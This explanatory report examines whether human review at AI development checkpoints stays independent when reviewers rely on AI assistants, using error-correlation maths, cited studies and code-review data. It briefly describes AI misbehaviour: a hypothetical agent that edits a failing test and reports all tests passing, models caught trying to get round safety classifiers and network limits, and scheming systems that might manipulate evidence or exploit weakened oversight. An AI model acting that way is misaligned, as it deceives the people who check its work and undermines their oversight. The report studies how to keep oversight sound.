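# Does human-only review stay independent when reviewers routinely use AI assistants?

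## What is human-only review, and how can AI reach it?

In human-only review, a person reaches a verdict on a case without seeing any AI-generated material about it. In assisted review, the person first sees AI-generated material about the case, such as a summary, an explanation, a critique or a verdict. Both take place at checkpoints, the points in building or releasing an AI system where work must stop until a person has judged it.

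Checkpoints are part of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines, in part, as deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The paper separates real-time oversight, in which someone can stop or correct a single output before it does harm, from two slower layers. In systemic oversight, developers watch behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Most judgements made while building a system resemble the slower layers. Nobody has to make them within seconds, so a developer could in principle let a person read the raw material.

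### What people decide on the way to release

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then use people's opinions to shape its behaviour. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict what raters prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that it assumes raters can recognise good performance. Raters often have to decide whether a confident answer is also true. The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who do this preference selection, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

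Before a model's release, staff and outside testers run evaluations, which are sets of tasks that test for dangerous abilities or unwanted conduct. Software can do much of the scoring, but the process still requires judgement. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the choices involved in automated red teaming, the search for ways to make a model misbehave. These include which behaviours to look for, how to construct the test environment, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. Someone must then decide whether the results put the model over a danger threshold. Anthropic concedes that it cannot be fully certain whether a model has crossed one of its own thresholds, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons.

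If a model behaves suspiciously in the tests or later in use, somebody has to investigate. Anthropic reports that monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company caught occasional attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored. Anthropic concludes that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. Unlike the percentage, that conclusion is an interpretation of transcripts. An investigator at this checkpoint has to decide whether the behaviour was an honest mistake, a shortcut or an attempt to deceive.

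The last step is sign-off. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for catastrophic risk, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. They use the report and the feedback on it to judge whether the evidence as a whole is enough.

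### Why a developer wants a check that does not depend on AI

AI can take over part of the work at each of these checkpoints. In training, for example, developers can replace or supplement human raters with a model that grades answers against a written set of principles. Dung and Mai note that this method can work even when the grading model and the model being trained share a starting point. This is convenient for training, but a grader with the same origin may miss the other model's mistakes.

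Suppose a family of models shares a blind spot and misclassifies fluent reports of unfinished work as reports of finished work. A grader from that family rewards such reports in training. A test-writing model from the same family writes no tests to catch them, and a monitoring model doesn't flag them. The people who sign off then receive a summary that correctly lists no recorded failures. The same error has passed through four stages, each of which appears to have produced a clean result.

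Dung and Mai use simple arithmetic to show how much it matters whether safeguards fail independently. Suppose ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and harm follows only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, that happens one time in ten billion. If the safeguards all fail in exactly the same conditions, it happens one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Real safeguards fall somewhere between these extremes. Bowkis and colleagues apply the same reasoning to evidence. Ten research papers may each suggest that a new model is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Ten separate findings would be reassuring, but if every paper relies on the same theory of how such models work, and nobody has noticed, the risk is much higher than the number of papers suggests.

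The worry also doesn't require a malicious model, though malice would make it worse. Anthropic warns that AI systems might come to do much of the research behind risk assessment, and that analysts would then have to consider whether those systems had manipulated key evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. It describes a more mundane possibility, that staff come to over-rely on the current model, safety infrastructure weakens as a result, and a later model exploits the weakness.

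Human review looks like a natural remedy for shared errors because reviewers were not trained on the model's data. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on software security, Ghanem (2026) argues that human reviewers and generative models are shaped by different processes, data and objectives, so he expects their errors to overlap less than those of two similar models. He also concedes that a second source of judgement need not be human. A deterministic program can report that a file changed, and it shares no blind spot with a language model on that point. But it cannot decide whether the specification it checks against was the right one, and it would also have trouble deciding whether an agent's account of the change was misleading.

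A model that learns from human approval also learns what people approve of by mistake. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this training concentrates the remaining errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A reviewer who has never seen any AI commentary on a case can therefore still miss a fault because of how the model was trained. Keeping AI material away from the reviewer protects one source of independence, but it cannot restore independence already lost through the model's training.

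### Three routes to one reviewer

A reviewer might have to judge whether a transcript shows deception. For example, a user asked an AI agent to fix a program until its tests passed. The agent failed to fix it, changed one of the tests, and reported that all tests now passed. It may have been deceiving the user, or it may have treated the test as faulty and left the change out of its report as a detail. To decide, the reviewer has to find the evidence in a long log.

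AI reaches this reviewer directly when a second model's opinion appears beside the transcript, such as "not deceptive, the agent corrected an outdated test". The review is then AI-assisted, and the reviewer's task changes from working out what happened to deciding whether to accept the model's account. A critique without a verdict has a similar but milder effect, because it determines which lines get attention. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that a decision is in effect automated if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it. The EDPS cites the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions made under the influence of a system's recommendations. It also says people hesitate to overrule a system because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified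 to challenge it. Both reasons would apply to a contract worker who has a long queue and a model that writes better than they do.

AI can reach a review upstream, by shaping what the reviewer sees without giving an opinion on the case. An AI system may choose which forty of many thousands of transcripts a person reads, and leave this one out. An AI search tool may return the log's passages about test results but not the line in which the agent edited the test. A model may also condense the log to one sentence, saying that the agent updated the test suite and confirmed that it passes. That sentence is true, but it leaves out the edit that the reviewer had to assess. EDPS describes how filtering options in this way shapes a decision before the person makes it. Bowkis and colleagues see the same tradeoff in research, where an agent could pick out a few key papers from hundreds. People would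 then have less to combine, but they would have to trust the agent's judgement of what matters.

The definition of human-only review is also hard to apply when AI helps before the reviewer starts reading. A summary is clearly AI-generated material about the case, but a complete, unedited transcript isn't, even if an AI system selected it. A developer could therefore call reading that transcript human-only without saying anything false, even though the reviewer can't recover the transcripts that the system left out, however carefully they read.

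Carry-over is the effect of earlier AI use on judgements that a person later makes without AI. The reviewer gets the raw log, a blank form and no assistant, so the review itself is fully human-only. But the reviewer may have read a thousand AI verdicts in the past year and learned from them to see altering a test as routine maintenance. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) cites research in which people took on an AI system's biases and reproduced them in later, unaided judgements. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, worry more about lost skill. They revive the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" argument that the more an automated system does, the less practised its human operators are when they have to step in.

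A reviewer who has become less skilled at reading logs will miss more faults, but not necessarily the ones the AI misses. Adopting the AI's standards is worse for a developer counting on a second opinion, because the reviewer will then tend to miss the same faults as the AI. Either problem can also affect training. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired or disengaged people approve fluent outputs, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and training then favours outputs that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

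The routes also need different remedies. An organisation can close the direct route by hiding the AI panel on the reviewer's screen. It must change how it assembles the queue and the case file to close the upstream route, and it cannot switch off carry-over temporarily.

### What "independent" can mean

In audits, "independent reviewer" usually means someone who does not work for the people under review. Ghanem cites IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, which calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer. Anthropic similarly requires that outside reviewers of its risk reports have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. Such rules make sense because developers who write their own safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy) are open to confirmation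 bias and conflicted incentives, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* observes. But two organisations can satisfy every clause of the standard and still share blind spots because they license the same model. An outside auditor who asks that model to summarise the agent's log may miss what the model misses, despite being contractually independent.

Independence can also concern exposure, meaning what the reviewer has seen before giving a verdict. By this measure, an employee who owns shares in the company but reads the raw log alone is more independent than the auditor.

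Independence can also concern whether errors coincide. In this stricter sense, a check is independent if its chance of missing a fault is the same whether or not the other check missed it. Ghanem insists that this is a property of a pair of checks, so the same reviewer may be independent of one model and not of another. He adds that a person's independence from a machine "erodes with exposure", so the two senses are related, but they are not the same. A reviewer who has seen none of the AI's output may still miss the agent's deception because it is subtle enough to escape almost anyone. Another may read the AI's verdict, distrust it, and go through the log without relying on it. When both checks miss a fault for the same reason, such as reliance on the same model, the result is a common-cause miss.

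Whether human-only review stays independent when reviewers routinely use AI depends on how much the AI influences them and whether their errors coincide. Who employs the reviewers also matters, mainly because it affects how candid they are, but changing their employer doesn't change how they are used to judging.

### Ways of going wrong with advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system says, or to overlook what it fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that people with this bias discount information that contradicts the system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers call it an error of commission when a person follows wrong advice, and an error of omission when a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The reviewer who endorses "not deceptive" despite contrary evidence in the log makes an error of commission,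 while one who never opens the log because the system gave no warning makes an error of omission. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), obliges providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of it. This requirement is modest, since a person can be aware of a bias and still exhibit it.

Anchoring is the influence of a first value or opinion on a later judgement, even when the person intends to judge afresh. Mitchell and colleagues write that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring often accompanies automation bias but does not depend on special respect for machines, since a colleague's hasty guess can also anchor a reviewer. Automation bias can also occur without anchoring, as in errors of omission, where the system has offered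 nothing that could act as an anchor.

Over-reliance is an outcome, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as accepting incorrect AI advice. A stricter definition is more useful for judging a checkpoint. It counts only cases where the AI system is wrong, the person follows it, and the person would have done better alone. A reviewer who would have misread the log anyway loses nothing on that case by following a bad suggestion. However, the stricter definition makes over-reliance harder to establish, because someone has to know how the person would have judged without the AI.

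The opposite error is under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". It lists overconfidence in one's own ability and distrust caused by a system's past errors among the causes of under-reliance. False alarms are a common source of disuse. After ten false warnings of deception, our reviewer may dismiss an eleventh that is correct. A rule that keeps all AI material from reviewers prevents them from following bad advice on the case, but they also miss any problems that good advice would have helped them catch.

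*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. This is a sensible aim for assisted review, but it differs from independence. Suppose the monitoring model is right more often than the reviewer, who knows this and follows it except where the log plainly contradicts it. The reviewer may well become more accurate, but will usually miss any deception that the monitor misses and that leaves no plain trace in the log. A developer who records two separate checks on such a transcript has mostly counted the same check twice.

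## How much does a human check lose when it stops being independent?

Suppose two checks look for the same fault. The first misses it with probability pA and the second with probability pB. If the checks are independent, the chance that both miss it is pA·pB. If their misses tend to coincide, the chance is higher, and Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a general formula for it:

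P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses. When ρ is 0, the second term disappears and the checks are statistically independent. When ρ is 1, the checks miss exactly the same faults.

If the monitor and the human review each miss 10% of faults, 1% of faults get past both when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), and 5.5% do when ρ = 0.5. The second check then catches only 45% of the faults that got past the first, down from 90%. Each check still misses 10% on its own, so a developer who measures their accuracy separately will not see the difference.

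For larger groups, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from survey sampling, where people in the same household or district tend to give similar answers. If n reviewers all have the same correlation ρ with one another, the effective number of reviewers is

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Five reviewers at ρ = 0.5 therefore count as about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more people helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is two. The formula describes how far to trust the average view of a group. The chance that every member misses a fault depends on why their misses coincide, so it can't be calculated by raising 10% to the power of 1.7.

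### How a reviewer can become more accurate and less useful

One reason is that the person copies the AI. The numbers in this example are invented. An AI check misses 10% of faults. A person working without it misses 20%, independently of the AI, so 2% of faults pass both checks. The developer then shows the person the AI's verdicts, and the person adopts them in half of all cases, whether or not the AI is right. The person's miss rate improves to 15%, halfway between 20% and 10%, but the share of faults that pass both checks rises from 2% to 6%.

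Out of 1,000 faults, suppose the AI catches 900 and misses 100. An unassisted person catches 80 of the 100 that the AI missed and lets 20 through. A person who adopts the AI's verdict half the time copies 50 of its misses and makes 10 mistakes of their own, so 60 get through. This person's accuracy improves only on the 900 faults the AI had already caught, where their misses fall from 180 to 90. Those extra catches don't help the developer, because the AI would have stopped the work anyway.

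| Reviewer | Misses out of 1,000 faults | Misses out of the 100 faults the AI missed | Faults that pass both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, unassisted | 200 | 20 | 2% |
| Same person, adopting the AI's verdict half the time | 150 | 60 | 6% |
| Weak, unassisted | 500 | 50 | 5% |

The third reviewer misses half of all faults and would score worst of the three on any test of individual accuracy. But this reviewer's misses are independent of the AI's, so only 5% of faults pass both checks. A weak but independent reviewer can thus add more than an accurate dependent one. In this example, an independent reviewer would have to miss more than 60% of all faults before the developer did better with the person who defers. The benefit of a second check depends on how often it catches faults that the first missed, and a reviewer's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to that.

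The example assumes that either check can stop the work, but at some checkpoints the AI only advises and the person decides alone. The faults that get through are then the ones the person misses, and deferring to the AI reduces them from 20% to 15%. The same deference weakens the review when the developer also runs the AI as a separate check and counts the person as a second one.

The example also leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who objects to everything misses nothing, and the harm from a weak reviewer's many false alarms may outweigh the benefit of the extra catches. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their own calculations leave out false alarms too, and want auditors who have measured their detection rate to publish their false-alarm rate with it.

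Finally, the example assumes that the person defers blindly. Someone who follows the AI mostly when it is right loses less, and experiments on advice-taking have measured how well people do this. Copying the AI's verdict lets extra faults through only when the AI has cleared something faulty, because it has already caught any fault it flags.

### Misses with a common cause

A backup can fail at the same time as the component it backs up. For example, two pumps that share a power supply will both stop if that supply fails. Engineers measure this risk with the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause and so disable its backup too. At a beta factor of 0 the failures are independent, and at 1 the backup is useless.

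Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this model to an AI system and the AI auditor that checks it. They say the two might share a model family and version, alignment data, tools, safety filters and hosting. With probability γ (gamma), something the two systems share makes both miss a fault. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. Each system's overall miss rate is therefore γ + (1−γ)q, and the chance that both miss is γ + (1−γ)q². The beta factor is γ divided by the miss rate of one system. With k reviewers of the same kind, the chance that all miss is γ + (1−γ)qᵏ. Adding reviewers soon shrinks the second term to almost nothing but doesn't reduce γ.

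Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate γ using results from Kohli (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. If each judge misses 10% of faults, γ is about 4.6% and the beta factor is 0.46. For comparison, Ghanem and Al-Bander cite beta factors of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 from IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard, for electronic systems of deliberately different design. They warn that their estimate is only indicative because Kohli's judges were not auditing anything.

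If γ is 4.6%, a panel of such models will let through at least 4.6% of faults, however many models it includes. One model working with an independent person would let through less than that if the person missed fewer than 46% of faults, since the model misses 10% and 10% of 46% is 4.6%. Even a weak reviewer, if independent, can therefore help more than any number of additional AI reviewers.

But the 4.6% is an upper limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit a critic, Toeda, with pointing out that the same correlation also fits a difficulty model, in which each fault has its own difficulty and none is certain to be missed. Both this model and the common-cause model predict that two reviewers will jointly miss 4.94% of faults. For nine reviewers, the common-cause model predicts 4.64% and the difficulty model 0.94%. Under the difficulty model, the independent person would have to miss fewer than about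 9% of faults to match the large AI panel. Because the predictions for pairs are the same, distinguishing the models would require testing groups of three or more reviewers.

This scheme treats human reviewers generously. Ghanem and Al-Bander give their highest grade for technical independence to an important check that a person redoes from scratch, because that person shares none of the listed components with the AI. Their numerical study includes people only through the probability that they report a fault once an AI auditor has found it. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, rather than measured, the values for this probability, which are 0.6 for an internal team and 1.0 for an auditor appointed by a third party. The study leaves out anything the human team might detect by itself.

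That grade suits a reviewer who actually repeats the check, but not one who just reads the AI's findings and agrees with them. The AI's verdict is then a shared component, although no inventory of models and tools would list it. In the deference example, copying accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points in the reviewer's miss rate, a beta factor of one third.

### Hard cases are hard for everyone

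The main objection to this argument is that unassisted people were never independent. If an agent hides its deception well, the transcript may fool a monitoring model and a careful person for that same reason, even if neither influences the other.

Programs written separately by different people can still share faults. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority output, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that hope in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how 27 students at two universities, working from one specification without communicating, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million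 random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's team later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in certain geometric calculations.

Eckhardt and Lee give every input a difficulty, which is the chance that a separately written version of a program will fail on it. Two versions written by programmers with no connection can still often fail together, because both are likely to fail on the difficult inputs. Ghanem extends the idea to two roles with different difficulty functions, such as a builder that introduces flaws and a tester that should find them. The chance that a flaw escapes both is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two functions, which is positive when the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the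 other.

Two reviewers can miss the same faults even if neither has seen the other's work, because some faults are hard for both. Suppose 90% of faults are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 55% of those. Each reviewer then misses 10% of all faults. If their misses were independent across all faults, 1% of faults would get past both reviewers. Instead, 3.25% do, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.25.

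The 2% starting point in the deference example was therefore too optimistic. Suppose the unassisted person misses 20% of all faults but half of those that the AI misses. Then 5% of faults pass both checks before any deference. If the person adopts the AI's verdict half the time, this rises to 7.5%, a loss of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 4 in the original example. In general, the loss is the AI's miss rate, times the share of cases in which the person defers, times the share of the AI's misses that the person would have caught alone. If the person would have caught none of them, the check was not independent to begin with, and deference causes no loss.

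The case for weak reviewers also depends on which faults they miss. Someone who misses half of all faults may well miss more than half of the hard ones. If this reviewer misses 80% of the faults the AI misses, 8% of all faults pass both checks, slightly worse than the 7.5% for the skilled person who defers half the time. A weak reviewer is worth having only if they are weak mainly on cases the AI handles well.

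A second check can still help when it isn't fully independent. Ron and colleagues repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents and ran 48 of the resulting programs in the main trial. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. But letting three programs vote still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. Reviewers and models that work from the same vague definition of deception could similarly make the same mistakes.

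### Could another AI supply the independence?

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If people share hard cases with AI anyway, a developer might prefer to buy a second opinion from another company's model, but this finding is a reason to doubt that choice. The researchers tested 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, sorted them into five bands by accuracy, and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for accuracy and treats different wrong answers as disagreement. The trend was stronger among instruction-trained models.

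Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with other data in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even after the researchers controlled for a shared developer.

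The 2026 measurements also find high correlations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so changing supplier helped only a little. In Kohli's main test, the mean correlation was 0.39 and rose to 0.46 when the judges wrote out their reasoning before answering. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

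For code, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers twelve models and 224 programming problems. Ghanem reports that a majority vote among five of the resulting programs achieved less than half the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the effective number depends on the reviewers' goal. On three language tasks, their 32 AI judges were worth about two votes when the researchers counted only right and wrong answers, but between 2.3 and 3.75 human labels when the aim was to reproduce the spread of human opinion on each question. A developer who quotes an effective number therefore has to say what the reviewers are supposed to achieve.

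These studies use different models and tasks, so they cannot show whether correlation has risen since Goel and colleagues wrote. Goel and colleagues found their trend by comparing stronger models with weaker ones, not by following the same developers over time. Still, given the later figures, a developer has little reason to expect several brands of model to provide several independent checks.

Difficulty explains only part of why models make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Kohli had 100 human answers to each question and could tell which questions divided people. Adjusting for this disagreement accounted for about 7% of the panel's shortfall from independence in the main test, and for at most about a third on any dataset, even when the questions were grouped more finely. So models share many mistakes on questions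 that people do not find especially hard, which a human check is well placed to catch.

Kohli's study can show that models share errors that people avoid, but it cannot count the errors that people and models have in common. It treated whatever most of the 100 people said as the correct answer to each question. If most people and all the models made the same mistake, the study would have recorded that mistake as correct.

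### Do people miss what models miss?

Ghanem concedes that people resemble each other but still expects them to err differently from machines. He cites work showing that deliberate changes to an input that reliably defeat a machine classifier affect people only under severe time pressure, and then far less. An attacker can disguise malicious software to pass a classifier, but the software still has to do its damage, which a human analyst can observe.

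These examples are attacks designed to exploit a machine's weaknesses, though, and ordinary mistakes in reading a transcript need not follow the same pattern. Language models also learn from human writing and may pick up human errors from it. Ghanem himself says that someone still has to measure the overlap between human and model errors.

Some evidence favours the objection. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people and language models on everyday reasoning problems and found similarities on individual questions, including questions that differed by just one word. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models and people made similar proportions of each type of error, though the order of the material affected models less consistently. The first result is more relevant to review, because two reviewers can make the same types of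 error on different cases.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, studied forecasting, where answers can eventually be checked against events instead of a human majority. On 568 questions, the errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 between individual people in earlier research he cites. But across five subject areas, a human forecasting community had tended to err in the same areas as the models even before ChatGPT's release (r = 0.87), and Spiro concludes that the models probably inherited human biases. This second correlation rests on only five areas and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The community was much more accurate than any of the models, so people can share a model's leanings and still correct many of its errors.

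Kohli's estimate suggests that people's answers are more independent than models' answers. Ten human answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, Kohli drew the human answers at random from the pool for each question instead of using real panels, which removes the effect of any habits that particular people share and leaves only the effect of difficult questions. Answers from colleagues who had the same training and read the same guidelines would probably be worth fewer effective votes.

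In a small experiment, Zietsman (2026) planted errors in short programs and asked four AI tools to review each program five times. One program broke a rule of medical record-keeping, under which a code for the external cause of an injury may not be the main diagnosis. All four tools missed the error every time. The program looked sensible, and nothing in it hinted at the rule. Someone who assigns diagnosis codes for a living would probably have noticed the error, but a programmer without medical experience probably would not, with or without an AI review to read. Zietsman chose the errors to test his hypothesis, so his detection rates are weak evidence about ordinary software. But the case shows that a human reviewer's independence can depend on knowledge that the models lack, and a developer who wants a separate check has to choose reviewers who have such knowledge.

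## Where in AI development does human review already rest on AI-prepared material?

The clearest public figures concern code. Developers use code to prepare training data, run training, score tests and monitor finished models, so a fault that reviewers miss can corrupt the evidence used in every later check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google post saying that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. Neither percentage measures how closely engineers read the code, since they can approve a change after reading every line or after only seeing that the tests passed.

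At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. An engineer may therefore review code that Claude wrote with Claude's comments beside it. If the engineer reads the comments first, the review is assisted. It is an inference that engineers do this, but such a tool would probably show them its findings.

Anthropic also tried the automated reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Those bugs had got past the people involved, so Claude and the engineers do not miss exactly the same things. But engineers wrote that code. Claude now writes most of the code, so the author and the automated reviewer may share blind spots. The test also measures only what Claude adds to human review. Anthropic would have to count the faults that Claude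 misses and an engineer catches to learn how much the engineers contribute.

Some staff at AI companies describe reading very little code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He adds that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, writes that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier, but that there is now no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read what the first one produced. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, says Anthropic is at a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews check the code and people step in only for exceptions. These individual remarks show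 that the practice exists, but not how common it is.

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. They also reviewed the automation figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, and found no measure of staff understanding and no threshold at which either company would slow down.

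Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year ago, and treats this as evidence that the code works. Corrections would also fall if staff had started checking less.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that had already reached that point. The company is mid-sized and sells software to other businesses, so its experience is only indirect evidence about AI developers.

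In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it merges. He and his colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. On their more cautious estimate, the researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5 times in each developer's output to AI use, but they warn that developers chose when to adopt it.

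| Measure | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that merged | 91% | 85% |

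The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. A silent approval can follow careful reading, so it is an imperfect sign of neglect. Still, close human attention did not keep up with the volume. Judging from these figures, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold. The number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

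If AI reviewed 84% of changes, as the table indicates, at most 16% can have had a human review and no AI review, down from at least 70% at the start. Some of that 16% may not count as human-only either, because AI tools write many pull-request titles, and a title is already a short account of the change. The figures show how often AI comments could have influenced reviewers, but not how often they did, because the data don't show whether people read the comments before or after forming their own view.

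### Why steady merge and revert rates do not show that scrutiny held

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix within 7 or 14 days than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

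A merge rate records the reviewers' own decisions, so it stays high if they become more lenient. A revert at least happens after the merge, but somebody has to notice the fault, trace it to the change and decide to undo the change instead of patching it. Faults that cause damage slowly or make the code harder to maintain may never lead to a revert. The revert rate can also look steady because the total number of pull requests is growing. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, while pull requests of all kinds rose 1.8 times. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes.

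Even if quality has held up, that is little evidence that human reviewers catch as many faults as before. Suppose human reviewers used to stop 30 of every 100 faulty changes, and now they stop 10 while the AI reviewer stops another 20. The same number of faults gets through, so the revert rate stays the same, but people catch a third of what they used to. A developer who counts human review as a separate safeguard needs to know about that loss and can't learn of it from the revert rate.

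Some evidence suggests that people review AI-written changes quite carefully. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-authored ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) similarly found that pull requests from four of five coding agents received more comments on average than those from people, although they merged faster. However, *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made jointly by people and AI closed without explicit review. Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as output grew.

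These results can all be true. Long discussions on a minority of changes can raise the average even when most changes get no discussion. Reviewers can also take an AI-written change as seriously as any other and still leave a larger share of changes unread because there are so many more of them.

### Can people find a fault that the tests miss?

Comments and approvals show that somebody reviewed a change, but not whether that person would have caught a fault. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting faults. Its 36 participants each did six short Python programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent fault that the checks missed in the other two. Participants could read, run and edit the code or question the agent, and they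 knew that passing the checks didn't guarantee a correct program.

Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high as when they had found the fault, so a reviewer's assurance at sign-off may be very weak evidence that the work is correct. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on the others.

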